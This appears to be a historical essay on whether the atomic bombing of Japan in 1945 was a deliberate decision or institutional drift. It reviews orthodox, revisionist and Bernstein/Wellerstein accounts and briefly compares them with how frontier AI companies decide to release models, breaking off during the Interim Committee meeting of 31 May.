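# Decision or drift in the use of the atomic bomb and the release of frontier AI

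## The bomb in 1945 and the meaning of decision and drift

On 6 August 1945 an American bomber dropped an atomic bomb on the Japanese city of Hiroshima. Three days later another bomber dropped a second bomb on Nagasaki, and on 14 August Japan surrendered. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The U.S. Army's official study (1957) credits the final decision to President Harry Truman, calling it "his and his alone". But Truman had held office for less than four months, and the programme that built the bombs had been running for years before he learned what it was for. Some historians think he chose between real options, and others think he let a plan already under way continue.

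Their disagreement is about how an organisation comes to do something very large, which is a separate question from whether the bombings were right. It also applies to the handful of companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, and release them one after another under pressure from investors, customers and rivals. Someone may have chosen each release, or each step may simply have led to the next.

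### The Manhattan Project and the people who ran it

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, with British and Canadian participation, that produced the first atomic bombs. It began with fear of Germany. In 1939 a small group of scientists warned the US government that atomic energy had military potential and that German researchers were already experimenting with it. In the U.S. Army's account, the programme's only purpose was to build a bomb before the Germans could. The work became an all-out effort shortly after December 1941. The Army set up its Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942, according to the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project*, and in September it put Leslie Groves, then a colonel, in charge.

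The scientists pursued two designs. The gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, into another, so that together they exceed the critical mass, the minimum amount that will explode. The implosion bomb uses plutonium, a metal the project made from uranium in reactors. A much larger sphere of high explosive surrounds a small sphere of plutonium, and the blast squeezes the plutonium until it is dense enough to explode. Groves trusted the gun design enough to use it without a full-scale test, but the implosion design was harder and needed one.

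Groves, soon a general, ran the project from day to day, and in July 1945 he drafted the order for the bombing. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, ranked above him and was the president's main adviser on the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist, directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed and built the weapons. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, led the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency that had managed the research before the Army became involved. He also chaired the small Military Policy Committee, whose policies Groves carried out. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, was Bush's alternate on the committee. General George Marshall was the Army's chief of staff. James Byrnes, a politician close to Truman, became Secretary of State in July 1945.

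President Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and Truman took over a project that was close to producing a bomb. Eleven days later Groves (1945) reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the project had spent 1.49 billion dollars by the end of March and expected to reach 1.95 billion by the end of June. It employed more than 90,000 people at its three main sites, in Tennessee, Washington state and New Mexico. Groves expected the first gun-type bomb about 1 August, and implosion bombs every ten days from late that month. The Air Force had trained a special unit to drop them, and its first members were about to leave for their base overseas.

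The fear that had started the project was gone by then. Groves wrote that there no longer seemed to be any possibility of a German bomb in this war, and no prospect of a Japanese one. His reason for continuing was that the bomb should help to win the war sooner and save American lives. He also wrote, "The target is and was always expected to be Japan." The word "always" should be read with some caution, because Groves was presenting his own project to a new president and the race had been against Germany. But the preparations did begin before Truman became president. According to the U.S. Army study, officers had drawn up a list of possible targets in Japan by the end of 1944.

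Truman also inherited one formal constraint. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, had promised that neither country would use the bomb against a third without the other's consent.

### From the first briefing to the surrender

Most of the dates below come from declassified papers that Burr (2005) collected for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. The Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb* lists the committee meetings, and the Department of Energy's *Potsdam and the Final Decision to Use the Bomb* covers the last week of July.

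- 25 April: Stimson and Groves give Truman his first full briefing on the bomb.
- Late April: The Target Committee, a group of officers and scientists, holds its first meeting and discusses Hiroshima.
- 8 May: Germany surrenders.
- 9 May: The Interim Committee, a civilian group under Stimson that advises on atomic policy, meets for the first time.
- 31 May and 1 June: The Interim Committee meets and recommends using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning.
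- 6 June: Stimson reports the recommendation to Truman.
- 12 June: Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory, sends Stimson the Franck Report, in which scientists there propose a demonstration first.
- 16 June: The Scientific Panel (Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence) reports that it sees no acceptable alternative to direct military use.
- 18 June: Truman and the Joint Chiefs of Staff review a plan to invade Japan on 1 November.
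- 21 June: The Interim Committee reaffirms its advice.
- 16 July: The project explodes an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test.
- 17 July: Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, completes a petition to Truman, who never sees it.
- 21 July: Groves's full report on the test reaches Truman at Potsdam, in Germany, where he is meeting Churchill and Stalin.
- 24 July: Truman tells Stalin that the United States has a new weapon, and agrees with Stimson to keep Kyoto off the target list.
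- 25 July: With Stimson's approval, General Thomas Handy signs the order to bomb Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki, and to drop further bombs as they become ready.
- 26 July: The United States, Britain and China demand Japan's surrender in the Potsdam Declaration, without mentioning the atomic bomb.
- 29 July: By this date Japan has rejected the declaration.
- 6 August: A gun-type bomb destroys Hiroshima and kills at least 70,000 people at once.
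- 8 August: The Soviet Union declares war on Japan.
- 9 August: An implosion bomb kills at least 39,000 people at once in Nagasaki, the alternate target for that day after Kokura.
- 10 August: Japan offers to surrender if the emperor keeps his position, and Truman halts the atomic bombing.
- 14 August: Truman tells a British diplomat that he has "no alternative" to a third bomb, as National Geographic (2020) relates, and hours later hears that Japan has surrendered.
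- 15 August: Emperor Hirohito announces the end of the war by radio.
- 2 September: Japanese representatives sign the surrender.

### Decision and drift

Two of the men in that list later gave accounts of it that are hard to reconcile. In a speech draft of December 1945, Truman wrote that at Potsdam he had made "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make". In an interview of about 1963, Groves complained of writers who imagined that the president had issued a formal paper giving a place and a date. "That is not the way it was done," he said. Wellerstein publishes both documents in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. He thinks Truman misrepresented the nature of the decision and Groves justified himself "to a fault".

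Part of the trouble is that "decision" can mean a signed order, a nod in a meeting, or a failure to object. In the strict sense, a decision must meet four conditions.

1. Power: someone could have stopped the action, and a refusal would have held in practice as well as on paper.
2. Alternative: that person compared the action with at least one real alternative, which may be delay or doing nothing.
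3. Facts: that person knew the facts that bore on the choice.
4. Time: that person acted while stopping was still practicable.

Drift is an outcome that people reach without such a choice, because each step followed from the last.

An alternative does not count if a junior member of staff wrote it down but nobody with power ever considered it. The facts condition fails when the organisation holds an important fact that the person choosing does not have. If nobody knows whether a bomb will work, the person choosing faces ordinary uncertainty and can still decide. The time to stop can run out when the aircraft releases the bomb, or earlier, when so many people have acted on the plan that reversing it is no longer feasible.

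The briefing of 25 April 1945 is a useful test case. Truman had the power to stop the project. He also had time, since no bomb yet existed and Groves expected the first in a little over three months. But an alternative was missing. According to the U.S. Army study, the meeting dealt with the political and diplomatic consequences of the weapon, and hardly at all with when, how or whether to use it. Stimson proposed a special committee to take up those questions and Truman agreed, which led to the Interim Committee.

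It is doubtful that the facts condition was met. Truman had a 23-page memorandum from Groves and three pages from Stimson, in a meeting that Wellerstein puts at 45 minutes at most. Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and said he did not like to read papers. Nobody yet had some of the other facts, such as the bomb's power. Groves then expected an implosion bomb to explode with the force of 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT, and after the Trinity test he raised his estimate to more than 15,000 to 20,000 tons. So Truman did not decide to use the bomb on 25 April, though nothing about that meeting prevented him from deciding later.

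Letting a plan proceed can be a decision if the person seriously considered stopping it. A project can drift even when diligent people carefully choose the city, the day and the height of the explosion, if nobody with power considers whether to go ahead at all. Any claim of decision or drift therefore has to specify the action, because Truman and Stimson could decide to spare Kyoto without anyone having decided to use the bomb.

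Neither "decision" nor "drift" is a term of praise or blame. A president may weigh every option with full information and still choose disastrously, while a project that nobody questioned may turn out well and its leaders may later remember it as a wise choice. Drift does not excuse anyone either, because a person who could have stopped something is answerable for it even if they never asked whether to stop it. The four conditions are also matters of degree, so it is usually better to ask which condition failed, and how badly, than to ask only whether something was a decision.

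### How an AI model reaches the public

A company brings out a frontier model in a series of steps and can stop at any of them. It first trains the model, using large clusters of computers and vast amounts of text and other data to adjust the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The company's own staff often start using the model well before customers do, for instance to write code or run experiments, which is called internal deployment. Testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software or doing AI research without human help, but not always before staff start using the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after".

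The company judges the test results against its safety framework, a published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes one such framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, in 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, and to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. It substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has chapters on risk reports and outside review, with an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all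 weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

Next, an internal body advises the executives, who sign off. At OpenAI this body is the Safety Advisory Group, which the company's leaders can override. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power, and finds it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its grades are those of a critic, but who can overrule whom is a matter of procedure. Companies then tend to release a model to a limited group of users before the general public. Governments may also step in at this point. In June 2026 Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier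 models, which was still unpublished according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. After release, a company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published for anyone to download.

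## How historians explain the use of the bomb

Americans began to argue about the bomb before the war had formally ended. The first critics objected on pacifist or religious grounds. In mid-1946 Norman Cousins and Thomas Finletter made the political charge, in the *Saturday Review of Literature*, that the United States had used the bomb to limit Soviet influence in East Asia. The official defence was a response to such critics. Historians call that defence the orthodox account and the political charge the revisionist one, although, as Kort points out in *The Historiography of Hiroshima* (2007), the revisionist account came first. The two camps have mostly argued about why Truman chose to use the bomb, while a smaller group of historians asks whether he made a decision at all.

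### Stimson and the orthodox account

The standard defence of the atomic bomb project came from the men who had run it. In February 1947 *Harper's Magazine* published "The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb" under Stimson's name. Groves, who had the documents to hand and his own reputation at stake, had pushed him to write something of the kind. According to Wellerstein's *The Decision to Use the Bomb* (2013), Groves sent several drafts to Harvey Bundy, Stimson's wartime assistant, in November 1946. Bundy's son McGeorge, who was helping Stimson with his memoirs, wrote most of the published version.

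Stimson argued that the government used the bomb only because it was the best way to end the war quickly with the fewest American deaths. In his memoirs he wrote that the rule was to use the bomb if it would speed victory, but not to delay victory in order to use it. He also implied that the Interim Committee had carefully considered whether to use the bomb. That was false, according to Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*. McGeorge Bundy conceded in a 1988 book that Stimson had overstated how much the government considered other options. Stimson also wrote in his article that he never heard the president or any other responsible official suggest that the country should not use atomic energy in the war, which is hard to reconcile with careful weighing.

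Herbert Feis gave the orthodox account its first thorough scholarly treatment in 1961. According to Walker's *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, Feis accepted the finding of the Strategic Bombing Survey, a US government study of 1946, that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the bomb, an invasion or a Soviet attack. He still considered the bombing justified, because American leaders believed it would save "probably tens of thousands" of American lives, and he held that their motive was military. Feis thus separated whether the bomb was necessary from why the leaders used it. Many later writers on both sides conflated the two questions again.

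The best evidence for the orthodox account became available only later. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's military signals, in an operation called Ultra, and its diplomatic telegrams, in one called Magic. In 1992 the military historian Edward Drea published a study of Ultra showing that from late June 1945 Japan had packed troops into Kyushu, the southern island where the Americans planned to land on 1 November. By early August the codebreakers counted almost twice as many defenders as planners had expected, and the true number was higher. Robert James Maddox, the orthodox side's most persistent polemicist, added evidence from the Magic telegrams in a 1995 book. He argued that Truman's advisers could see from them that Japan would not surrender on acceptable terms and was preparing for a final battle. Kort, who also defends Truman, thinks such work "shattered the revisionist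 case".

It seriously weakened the claim that Japan was about to surrender, but it is weaker support for Stimson's account that Truman had to choose between the bomb and an invasion. In an interview with Voices of the Manhattan Project (2016), an oral history collection, Walker points out that the landing was three months away when the first bomb fell, and that much could have happened in between. Planners also did not treat the bomb and the invasion as alternatives. They kept preparing the invasion and expected to drop more bombs as the factories delivered them.

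The dispute over how many Americans would have died in an invasion has been bitter. After the war Truman spoke of half a million American deaths. Rufus Miles found in 1985 that wartime planners had never projected more than 20,000, and Bernstein, working from newer records, put the worst forecast at 46,000. Kort answers that those forecasts date from before the build-up on Kyushu, and that Maddox had documents showing that Truman and his advisers saw estimates of 500,000 casualties or more. Casualties normally include the wounded, so that figure does not match Truman's half a million dead. D. M. Giangreco writes that the Pentagon expected a million American dead, according to the summary of his book in Shepherd Express' *Truman and the Bomb*. Walker still says there is no evidence that anyone gave Truman a figure in the hundreds of thousands before Hiroshima, and he doubts that it matters.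 About 3,000 American soldiers and Marines died in July 1945, a month without a major land battle, and he thinks Truman would have used the bomb to save far fewer. The forecasts matter more to whether the bombing was justified than to why it happened.

In the orthodox account, wise men deliberated in the Interim Committee, while the officers and scientists of the Target Committee did the staff work of finding suitable cities once the leaders had made their decision. The view that the president decided remains current. *Truman's impossible atomic calculus* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), a review of James M. Scott's new history *Empire of Ashes*, describes Truman taking "the fateful decision" after only a few months in office.

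### Alperovitz and atomic diplomacy

Gar Alperovitz published *Atomic Diplomacy* in 1965, when the Vietnam War was making many Americans uneasy about their country's foreign policy. He agreed with Feis that the United States did not need the bomb to win, and argued that Truman used it mainly to impress the Soviet Union. In his account, Truman put off a confrontation with Stalin over Eastern Europe until he had the bomb. Truman also hoped to end the war before Soviet armies could take Manchuria, so he did not pursue options that might have brought peace without the bomb.

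The documents do show that American leaders connected the bomb with Russia. On 15 May 1945 Stimson wrote in his diary that it would be terrible to gamble for high stakes in diplomacy "without having your master card in your hand", meaning the bomb. Truman told Stimson, and separately the diplomat Joseph Davies, that he was delaying the Potsdam conference until after the test. The revisionists' best evidence comes from Byrnes, who told the Secretary of the Navy on 28 July that he was most anxious to finish the Japanese affair "before the Russians got in".

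Critics of Alperovitz have attacked his use of such evidence. In 1973 Maddox checked his footnotes and found quotations taken out of context. In one case, according to Kort, Alperovitz cut words from a remark by Byrnes about dictating terms to Japan, which made Byrnes seem to be talking about the Soviet Union. The sources have problems too. Szilard recalled in 1949 that Byrnes had told him that "possessing and demonstrating" the bomb would make Russia more manageable in Europe. Bernstein noticed that when Szilard told the story again in 1960, he mentioned only possession. The difference matters because Byrnes could have thought it useful to have the bomb without wanting to drop it on a city.

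Bernstein also reads the "master card" entry differently, as Stimson's advice to Truman not to negotiate until he knew whether the bomb worked, and so whether he had to make concessions. Bernstein finds no plan for a later showdown, and no sign that Truman tried to delay Japan's surrender so that he could use the bomb first. He accepts that Truman and Byrnes probably wanted to delay or prevent the Soviet attack on Japan. But a president would use the bomb as soon as he could whether he wanted to end the war before the Russians arrived or end it to save American soldiers, so the same documents fit either motive. Evidence that the bomb affected diplomacy therefore does not show that Truman used it for diplomatic reasons.

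Truman's own papers from Potsdam, published in the early 1980s, did not settle the matter. After his first meeting with Stalin he wrote in his diary that the Soviet attack would mean "Fini Japs". On 18 July he told his wife that the war would now end a year sooner. The same day he wrote in the diary that Japan would fold before Russia came in, once "Manhattan appears over their homeland". Historians can choose among these lines to support Alperovitz, Stimson or neither, and Walker doubts that Truman had thought any of them through when he jotted them down.

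Alperovitz claims that Washington turned down a peace. According to him, Japan would have surrendered in the summer of 1945 if the Allies had promised to let Hirohito keep his throne, and Truman knew it. On 28 May, Joseph Grew, the acting Secretary of State, urged Truman to make that promise. Truman liked the idea but put it off. A draft of the Potsdam Declaration contained the promise, but Byrnes removed it after Cordell Hull, a former Secretary of State, warned that it might stiffen Japanese resistance and cause political trouble at home. The military chiefs also wanted different wording. In August, after both bombs and the Soviet attack, the United States let the emperor stay. Stimson himself wrote in 1948 that the United States might have prolonged the war by delaying the statement of its position.

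The Magic telegrams are the strongest reply. In July the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, asked his ambassador in Moscow, Naotake Sato, to seek Soviet mediation. In one message, which revisionists often quote, Togo named the demand for unconditional surrender as the main obstacle to peace. Marshall asked John Weckerling, an intelligence chief who knew Japan well, what the message meant. Weckerling thought it was most likely an attempt to exploit American war-weariness. Sato kept asking Togo what terms Japan would accept, but Togo could not tell him because the government in Tokyo had not agreed on any. The military faction wanted to keep the emperor, avoid occupation, and have Japan disarm its own troops and try its own war criminals. In Voices of the Manhattan Project, Walker says the Weckerling memorandum refutes the claim that American leaders knew Japan was ready to give in.

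Still, Bernstein thinks the government was probably wrong not to offer the promise earlier. He attributes the failure to the leaders' fear of looking weak, Truman's reluctance to depart openly from Roosevelt's policy, and secrecy, rather than to a plot. At a meeting on 29 May to discuss Grew's proposal, Stimson could not mention the bomb, which he considered decisive for the timing, because some of the people in the room were not supposed to know about it.

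Revisionists are interested in the Interim Committee mainly because Byrnes sat on it as Truman's representative and argued for keeping the bomb secret from the Soviets. The committee's reversal in June, when it advised Truman to tell Stalin about the bomb before it was used, fits their argument less well. The Target Committee is of little use for an argument about Moscow, but in 1985 Kai Erikson used the choice of target to make one. He asked why the Americans had not first bombed a thinly populated place, and gave as the main reason a wish "to make a loud announcement to the Russians".

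Stimson and Alperovitz disagree only about what Truman hoped to gain by using the bomb. In both accounts he knows what the bomb is for, compares it with other courses of action and chooses it. Wellerstein objected in 2013 that both versions credit Truman with too much foresight. In the orthodox version he weighs moral questions that nobody was yet asking, and in the revisionist version he is "too clever by half".

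### The assumption Truman inherited

Two works published in 1975 moved the starting point of the explanation back to Roosevelt. In *A World Destroyed*, Martin Sherwin found that from the beginning of the Manhattan Project, senior officials left open how they would use the bomb but never seriously questioned whether they would. He agreed with Alperovitz that they also saw it as a source of diplomatic leverage, but considered that motive secondary. By 1981 Sherwin had become more critical, arguing that Truman had prolonged the war by waiting for the bomb when he might have softened the surrender terms.

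Bernstein's article, published the same year, contains the fullest statement of the inherited assumption. In October 1942 Stimson told Groves that his job was to end the war by finishing the bomb as early as he could, and that even one day was worth saving. By 1944 officials were writing comfortably about what would happen after its use. The most telling part of Bernstein's evidence is what happened to Roosevelt's doubts. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a memorandum saying that they "might perhaps, after mature consideration" use the bomb against Japan. Three days later Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush whether to drop it on the Japanese or only threaten them with it. Bush replied that the question could wait, and Roosevelt agreed. There is no reliable record that he raised it again before he died. The American copy of the memorandum was misfiled under a British code name until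 late June 1945, and by then nobody remarked on the cautious wording.

Truman could legally have changed course, but Bernstein thinks this was unlikely because Truman was following a president whom he and much of the country revered, he relied on that president's advisers, and the project had its own momentum. The one adviser close to him who may have challenged the bombing, Admiral William Leahy, had spent years predicting that the bomb would not work, so his opinion carried little weight. Truman's question was therefore how to carry out Roosevelt's policy. Bernstein calls the outcome "the implementation of an assumption" rather than a carefully weighed decision.

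He tests this against five alternatives that critics have proposed:

- waiting for the Soviet attack
- warning Japan or demonstrating the bomb
- promising to keep the emperor
- following up Japan's approaches to Moscow
- relying on blockade and ordinary bombing

Each alternative looked slower or riskier to the people in charge. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, believed that a blockade would be enough, but Army leaders had little faith in sea power. Bernstein thinks that Marshall, whom Truman admired, could have forced a reassessment, but Marshall saw an invasion as the likely alternative and wanted to avoid it. Critics ask why Truman did not try harder to avoid using the bomb. Bernstein answers that avoiding it was "precisely what they were not trying to do". Nobody in power drew up a list like the one above, because nobody was looking for a substitute.

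Bernstein thinks the United States would have bombed Japan in the same way if the Soviet Union had not existed. The prospect of impressing Stalin was a "bonus" that gave American leaders one less reason to reconsider. Had they expected the bombing to damage their position after the war, he believes, they would probably have done so. He says the Interim Committee discussed how to use the bomb but never whether to use it. Choosing targets was part of deciding how, and he notes that Stimson and Truman did consider the Soviet Union there. They spared Kyoto partly because destroying it might turn the Japanese towards Russia.

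Alperovitz replied to Bernstein and Sherwin in a new edition of his book in 1985. He argued that Roosevelt's legacy could not have bound Truman so tightly, because Japan's position had changed so much by the summer of 1945 that Truman had wide latitude to revise Roosevelt's policy. He added that several prominent men had told Truman the bomb was unnecessary, naming Leahy, General Dwight Eisenhower and Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy. Bernstein later disputed the claim about Eisenhower, but Alperovitz's general point has force. An inherited assumption that the bomb would be used explains why Truman did not question its use at first. It explains less well why he did not question it in July, when the war looked very different from the one Roosevelt had known.

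Other historians explained the bomb's use by how the organisation behind it worked. In *Fighting to a Finish* (1988), Leon Sigal argued that in practice Truman could only stop the bombing, while Groves and other officers settled the targets and the timing. Groves wanted to justify the project's cost, and he avoided giving Truman options that might upset the plan. On this account the Target Committee matters more than the Interim Committee, because officers were settling what actually happened. Walker found this useful but incomplete, since Sigal did not explain why Truman and Stimson never took firmer control. Michael Sherry, a historian of American air power, traced the atomic attacks to years of bombing cities and to "incremental decisions". Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, also doubts that there was a decision in the usual sense.

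### Walker's consensus

In his 1990 survey of the literature, Walker thought that most scholars had settled on a middle position, that the United States used the bomb mainly for military reasons and secondarily for diplomatic ones, and that its leaders had always assumed they would use it and saw no reason not to. He also reported a consensus that the bomb had not been needed to avoid an invasion and end the war within a relatively short time. Revisionists seized on that sentence, and Walker, then the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was annoyed that they quoted him as the conservative official who agreed with them. He wrote a short book, *Prompt and Utter Destruction*, partly to set out his own view. By the 2016 interview he was arguing that Truman used the bomb for the reason he gave, to end the war as soon as possible.

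The consensus has never been complete. Kort regards it as a milder form of revisionism. When Walker presented it at a workshop in Washington in 2013, another historian, Peter Kuznik, promptly defended the revisionist view.

Walker also addresses why Japan surrendered, a separate debate that draws on Japanese sources. He argues that Hiroshima convinced the emperor that the war had to end, and that the Soviet invasion was a second shock, greater than the Americans had foreseen. He is persuaded by the military historian Richard Frank's suggestion that the bomb moved Hirohito, while the Soviet attack persuaded the generals commanding armies in China and elsewhere in Asia to obey him. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, working from Japanese sources, gives the Soviet attack more weight. Scott, talking to Shermer (2026) in *Could World War II Have Ended Without the Atomic Bomb?*, argues that Nagasaki was decisive.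 Wellerstein doubts that anyone can separate the effects of these events. This debate doesn't directly explain why the Americans used the bomb, since nobody in Washington knew in July what would make Japan surrender.

Walker calls the use of the bomb an easy and obvious decision for Truman but also says there was no real deliberation, which leaves the nature of the choice somewhat unclear. Both descriptions can be right only if a decision can be made without anyone considering the alternative. Wellerstein, summarizing the consensus, says it is not clear that Truman ever made much of a decision.

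### Wellerstein and the question of what Truman knew

Wellerstein pursued that doubt in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, which appeared in December 2025. He considers "why did Truman decide?" a badly framed question, and first asks what Truman understood and whether he decided anything. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* outlines the book's account, in which the project was "essentially self-sustaining" when Truman inherited it and he mainly let it continue. Groves had similarly described Truman's decision as one of "noninterference" in his memoirs, which Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman* quotes.

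Kyoto was the exception, because Truman backed Stimson's wish to keep it off the target list. On his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein argues that the debate over Kyoto led Truman to crucially misunderstand the choice, thinking it was between a city and a military base, and so to believe that Hiroshima was the base. On this reading, Truman also did not expect the second bomb so soon, and when he learned what had happened he took control and stopped the atomic attacks.

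In Wellerstein's account, Truman took no part in the work of either committee. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (2025) explains that presidents did not normally choose targets, and that the project existed to give the military a new weapon. Its scientists and their backers wanted to learn as much as possible about the weapon's effects, so the Target Committee gave the choice of city more thought than usual. If Wellerstein is right, people far below the president decided what the bomb would do to a city, and the president misunderstood their decision.

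Wellerstein reached this view by trusting only what people wrote down at the time. He told AIP's *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history* (2026) that historians have assumed Truman must have seen the order for the bombing, but that he has found no contemporary evidence of this. He also treats knowledge as a matter of degree, comparing Truman's understanding with the discovery of oxygen, which in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account happened gradually. Truman could have heard the word "Hiroshima" many times without grasping that it was a large city full of civilians.

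Reviewers in 2026 received the book warmly, and it won that year's Harry S. Truman Book Award. The reviews collected in Wellerstein, *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Reviews*, are all favourable, as expected on an author's own page. Complaints have been minor. Ross finds the chapters on 1945 to 1950 brisker than the rest. Lauder, in *The Burden of the Bomb*, regrets that Wellerstein missed Warner Schilling's article on the hydrogen bomb, subtitled "How to Decide without Actually Choosing", which argued that presidents tend to make the smallest decision available to keep their options open. Lauder thinks Truman's assent to the target list was the clearest case of this. *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will* (Horgan, 2026), by a colleague and friend of Wellerstein, puts "decision" in quotation marks.

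Other historians' evidence raises more serious objections. Wellerstein has to argue partly from what is missing from the files, which proves little about a secret project run through conversation. One of Bernstein's footnotes records that Byrnes told Truman of the Interim Committee's 1 June recommendation to bomb a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. If Byrnes used those words, Truman had reason to expect civilian deaths, whatever he later wrote about a purely military target. Byrnes also recalled that Truman called the use of the bomb regrettable but saw no way of avoiding it, which suggests that Truman had considered whether to use it. Bernstein dismisses such remarks as ritual. According to Shepherd Express, Giangreco says Truman knew more about the project before he became president than he let on.

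These objections count against Wellerstein's claim about what Truman knew, which is the newest part of his argument and the easiest to overturn. They matter less to the claim he shares with Bernstein, that nobody with power compared using the bomb with not using it, because a fully informed Truman could still have let the plan go ahead without making that comparison.

### Agreement or drift

Defenders of the orthodox account can reasonably answer Bernstein and Wellerstein that people who agree do not hold debates. Walker says Truman's advisers in the summer of 1945 were not split between supporters and opponents of the bomb. It was obvious to everyone around him that a weapon that might end a terrible war should be used, and American aircraft were already burning Japanese cities. Either drift or a decision on which everyone agreed would therefore leave a thin record of discussion.

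So the useful evidence concerns the few occasions when someone raised an alternative. The best for the orthodox side is the White House meeting of 18 June. At Truman's invitation, John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, proposed warning the emperor about the bomb before using it. The others objected that nobody could be sure the bomb would work, and that a failure after a warning might stiffen Japanese resistance. The meeting therefore rejected a real alternative for a reason, although McCloy was proposing only a warning first and was not asking whether to use the bomb. The reason was also weaker than it sounded. Groves had told Truman in April that the gun-type bomb would not need a test, and the scientists were confident of it. Walker finds it curious that Truman and his advisers seemed hardly aware that the project was building two kinds of bomb. The objection was weaker still after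 the Trinity test, but by then the plan was nearly complete, and there is no sign that the group went back to McCloy's idea.

How the agreement came about also matters. Most members of the Interim Committee had known about the project before they joined, and several had helped to run it. Only Ralph Bard called for an explicit warning to Japan, and Bernstein points out that he was also the only member, with one possible exception, who had not known of the bomb before his appointment. Bard is a single case, and he too wanted a warning, not a refusal to use the bomb. But if using the bomb had been as obvious a choice as Walker says, it should have looked about as obvious to a newcomer.

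## The Interim Committee and the assumption of use

Bard was one of the Interim Committee's eight members. They could question the scientists and generals who ran the project, and nothing prevented them from asking whether the United States should use the bomb at all. Bernstein found that they never asked. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, finds no evidence that any senior American official did. Officials discussed, sometimes heatedly, how, where and when to use it.

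### The task and the members

According to the U.S. Army study, Truman approved the committee on 25 April to consider whether, when and how to use the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) describes a narrower official task, which does not mention using the bomb. The members were to study temporary wartime controls and later publicity, and to recommend policy on post-war research, development and control, along with the necessary laws. *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, from the Department of Energy's information office (OSTI), and *The Interim Committee Report* both describe a wider task that included recommending the "proper use" of atomic weapons in wartime, which assumes that they would be used.

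R. Gordon Arneson, the lieutenant who took the committee's notes, remembered the limit as deliberate. He told Johnson (1990), in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*, that Stimson "did not ask their opinion about use" because Stimson thought he and Marshall should advise the president on that. Arneson was speaking in 1989, forty-four years later, and his account is a little too simple, since the committee did recommend using the bomb as soon as possible. But it fits the committee's official task and the work on publicity. Malloy found that by 25 May, six days before the committee discussed targets, Stimson's aides had outlined the statement the president would issue after the bombing.

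Stimson chaired the committee. His deputy was George Harrison, the president of the New York Life Insurance Company and a consultant in Stimson's office. Byrnes held no government post at the time and sat as Truman's personal representative. Bard was from the Navy Department, and William Clayton was an assistant secretary for economic affairs at the State Department. The other three members were Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, a physicist and the brother of Arthur Compton. Marshall and Groves were not members but attended several meetings. The four scientists on the Scientific Panel attended by invitation, as did four industrialists on 1 June.

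None of these people was an expert on Japan. The government's experts included Grew, a former ambassador to Tokyo, and Eugene Dooman, the State Department's specialist on the Far East. Both had been at the meeting of 29 May, where Stimson put off the promise to keep the emperor because he could not mention the bomb in front of them. So within three days, one group that did not know about the bomb discussed changing the surrender terms to end the war, and another met to discuss the bomb but did not have the terms on its agenda. Malloy thinks this separation shaped everything that followed. According to McCloy, Stimson understood that he had only postponed the matter and would have to return to it before the bombing. He did so at Potsdam in July, but by then Truman and Byrnes would not make the promise.

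### The meeting of 31 May

The committee met at the Pentagon at ten in the morning. Stimson asked the members to see the project as "a new relationship of man to the universe", not just a source of weapons. They spent most of the morning discussing the world after the war. Oppenheimer believed that a far more powerful weapon, the later hydrogen bomb, was possible. Lawrence wanted the country to build a large stockpile. The group debated how much to tell the Soviet Union, and Marshall suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the Trinity test. According to Burr, the notes also cover secrecy, the bomb's military effect on Japan and the problem of "undesirable scientists".

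The committee broke for lunch at 1:15, and Marshall left to attend to other work. He was the highest-ranking officer involved, and he was absent when the committee settled on a plan for the first use. He had suggested a different plan to Stimson two days earlier. The Americans, he said, might first hit "straight military objectives such as a large naval installation". If that did not bring a result, he thought they should name several manufacturing areas and warn the people there to leave before destroying any of them.

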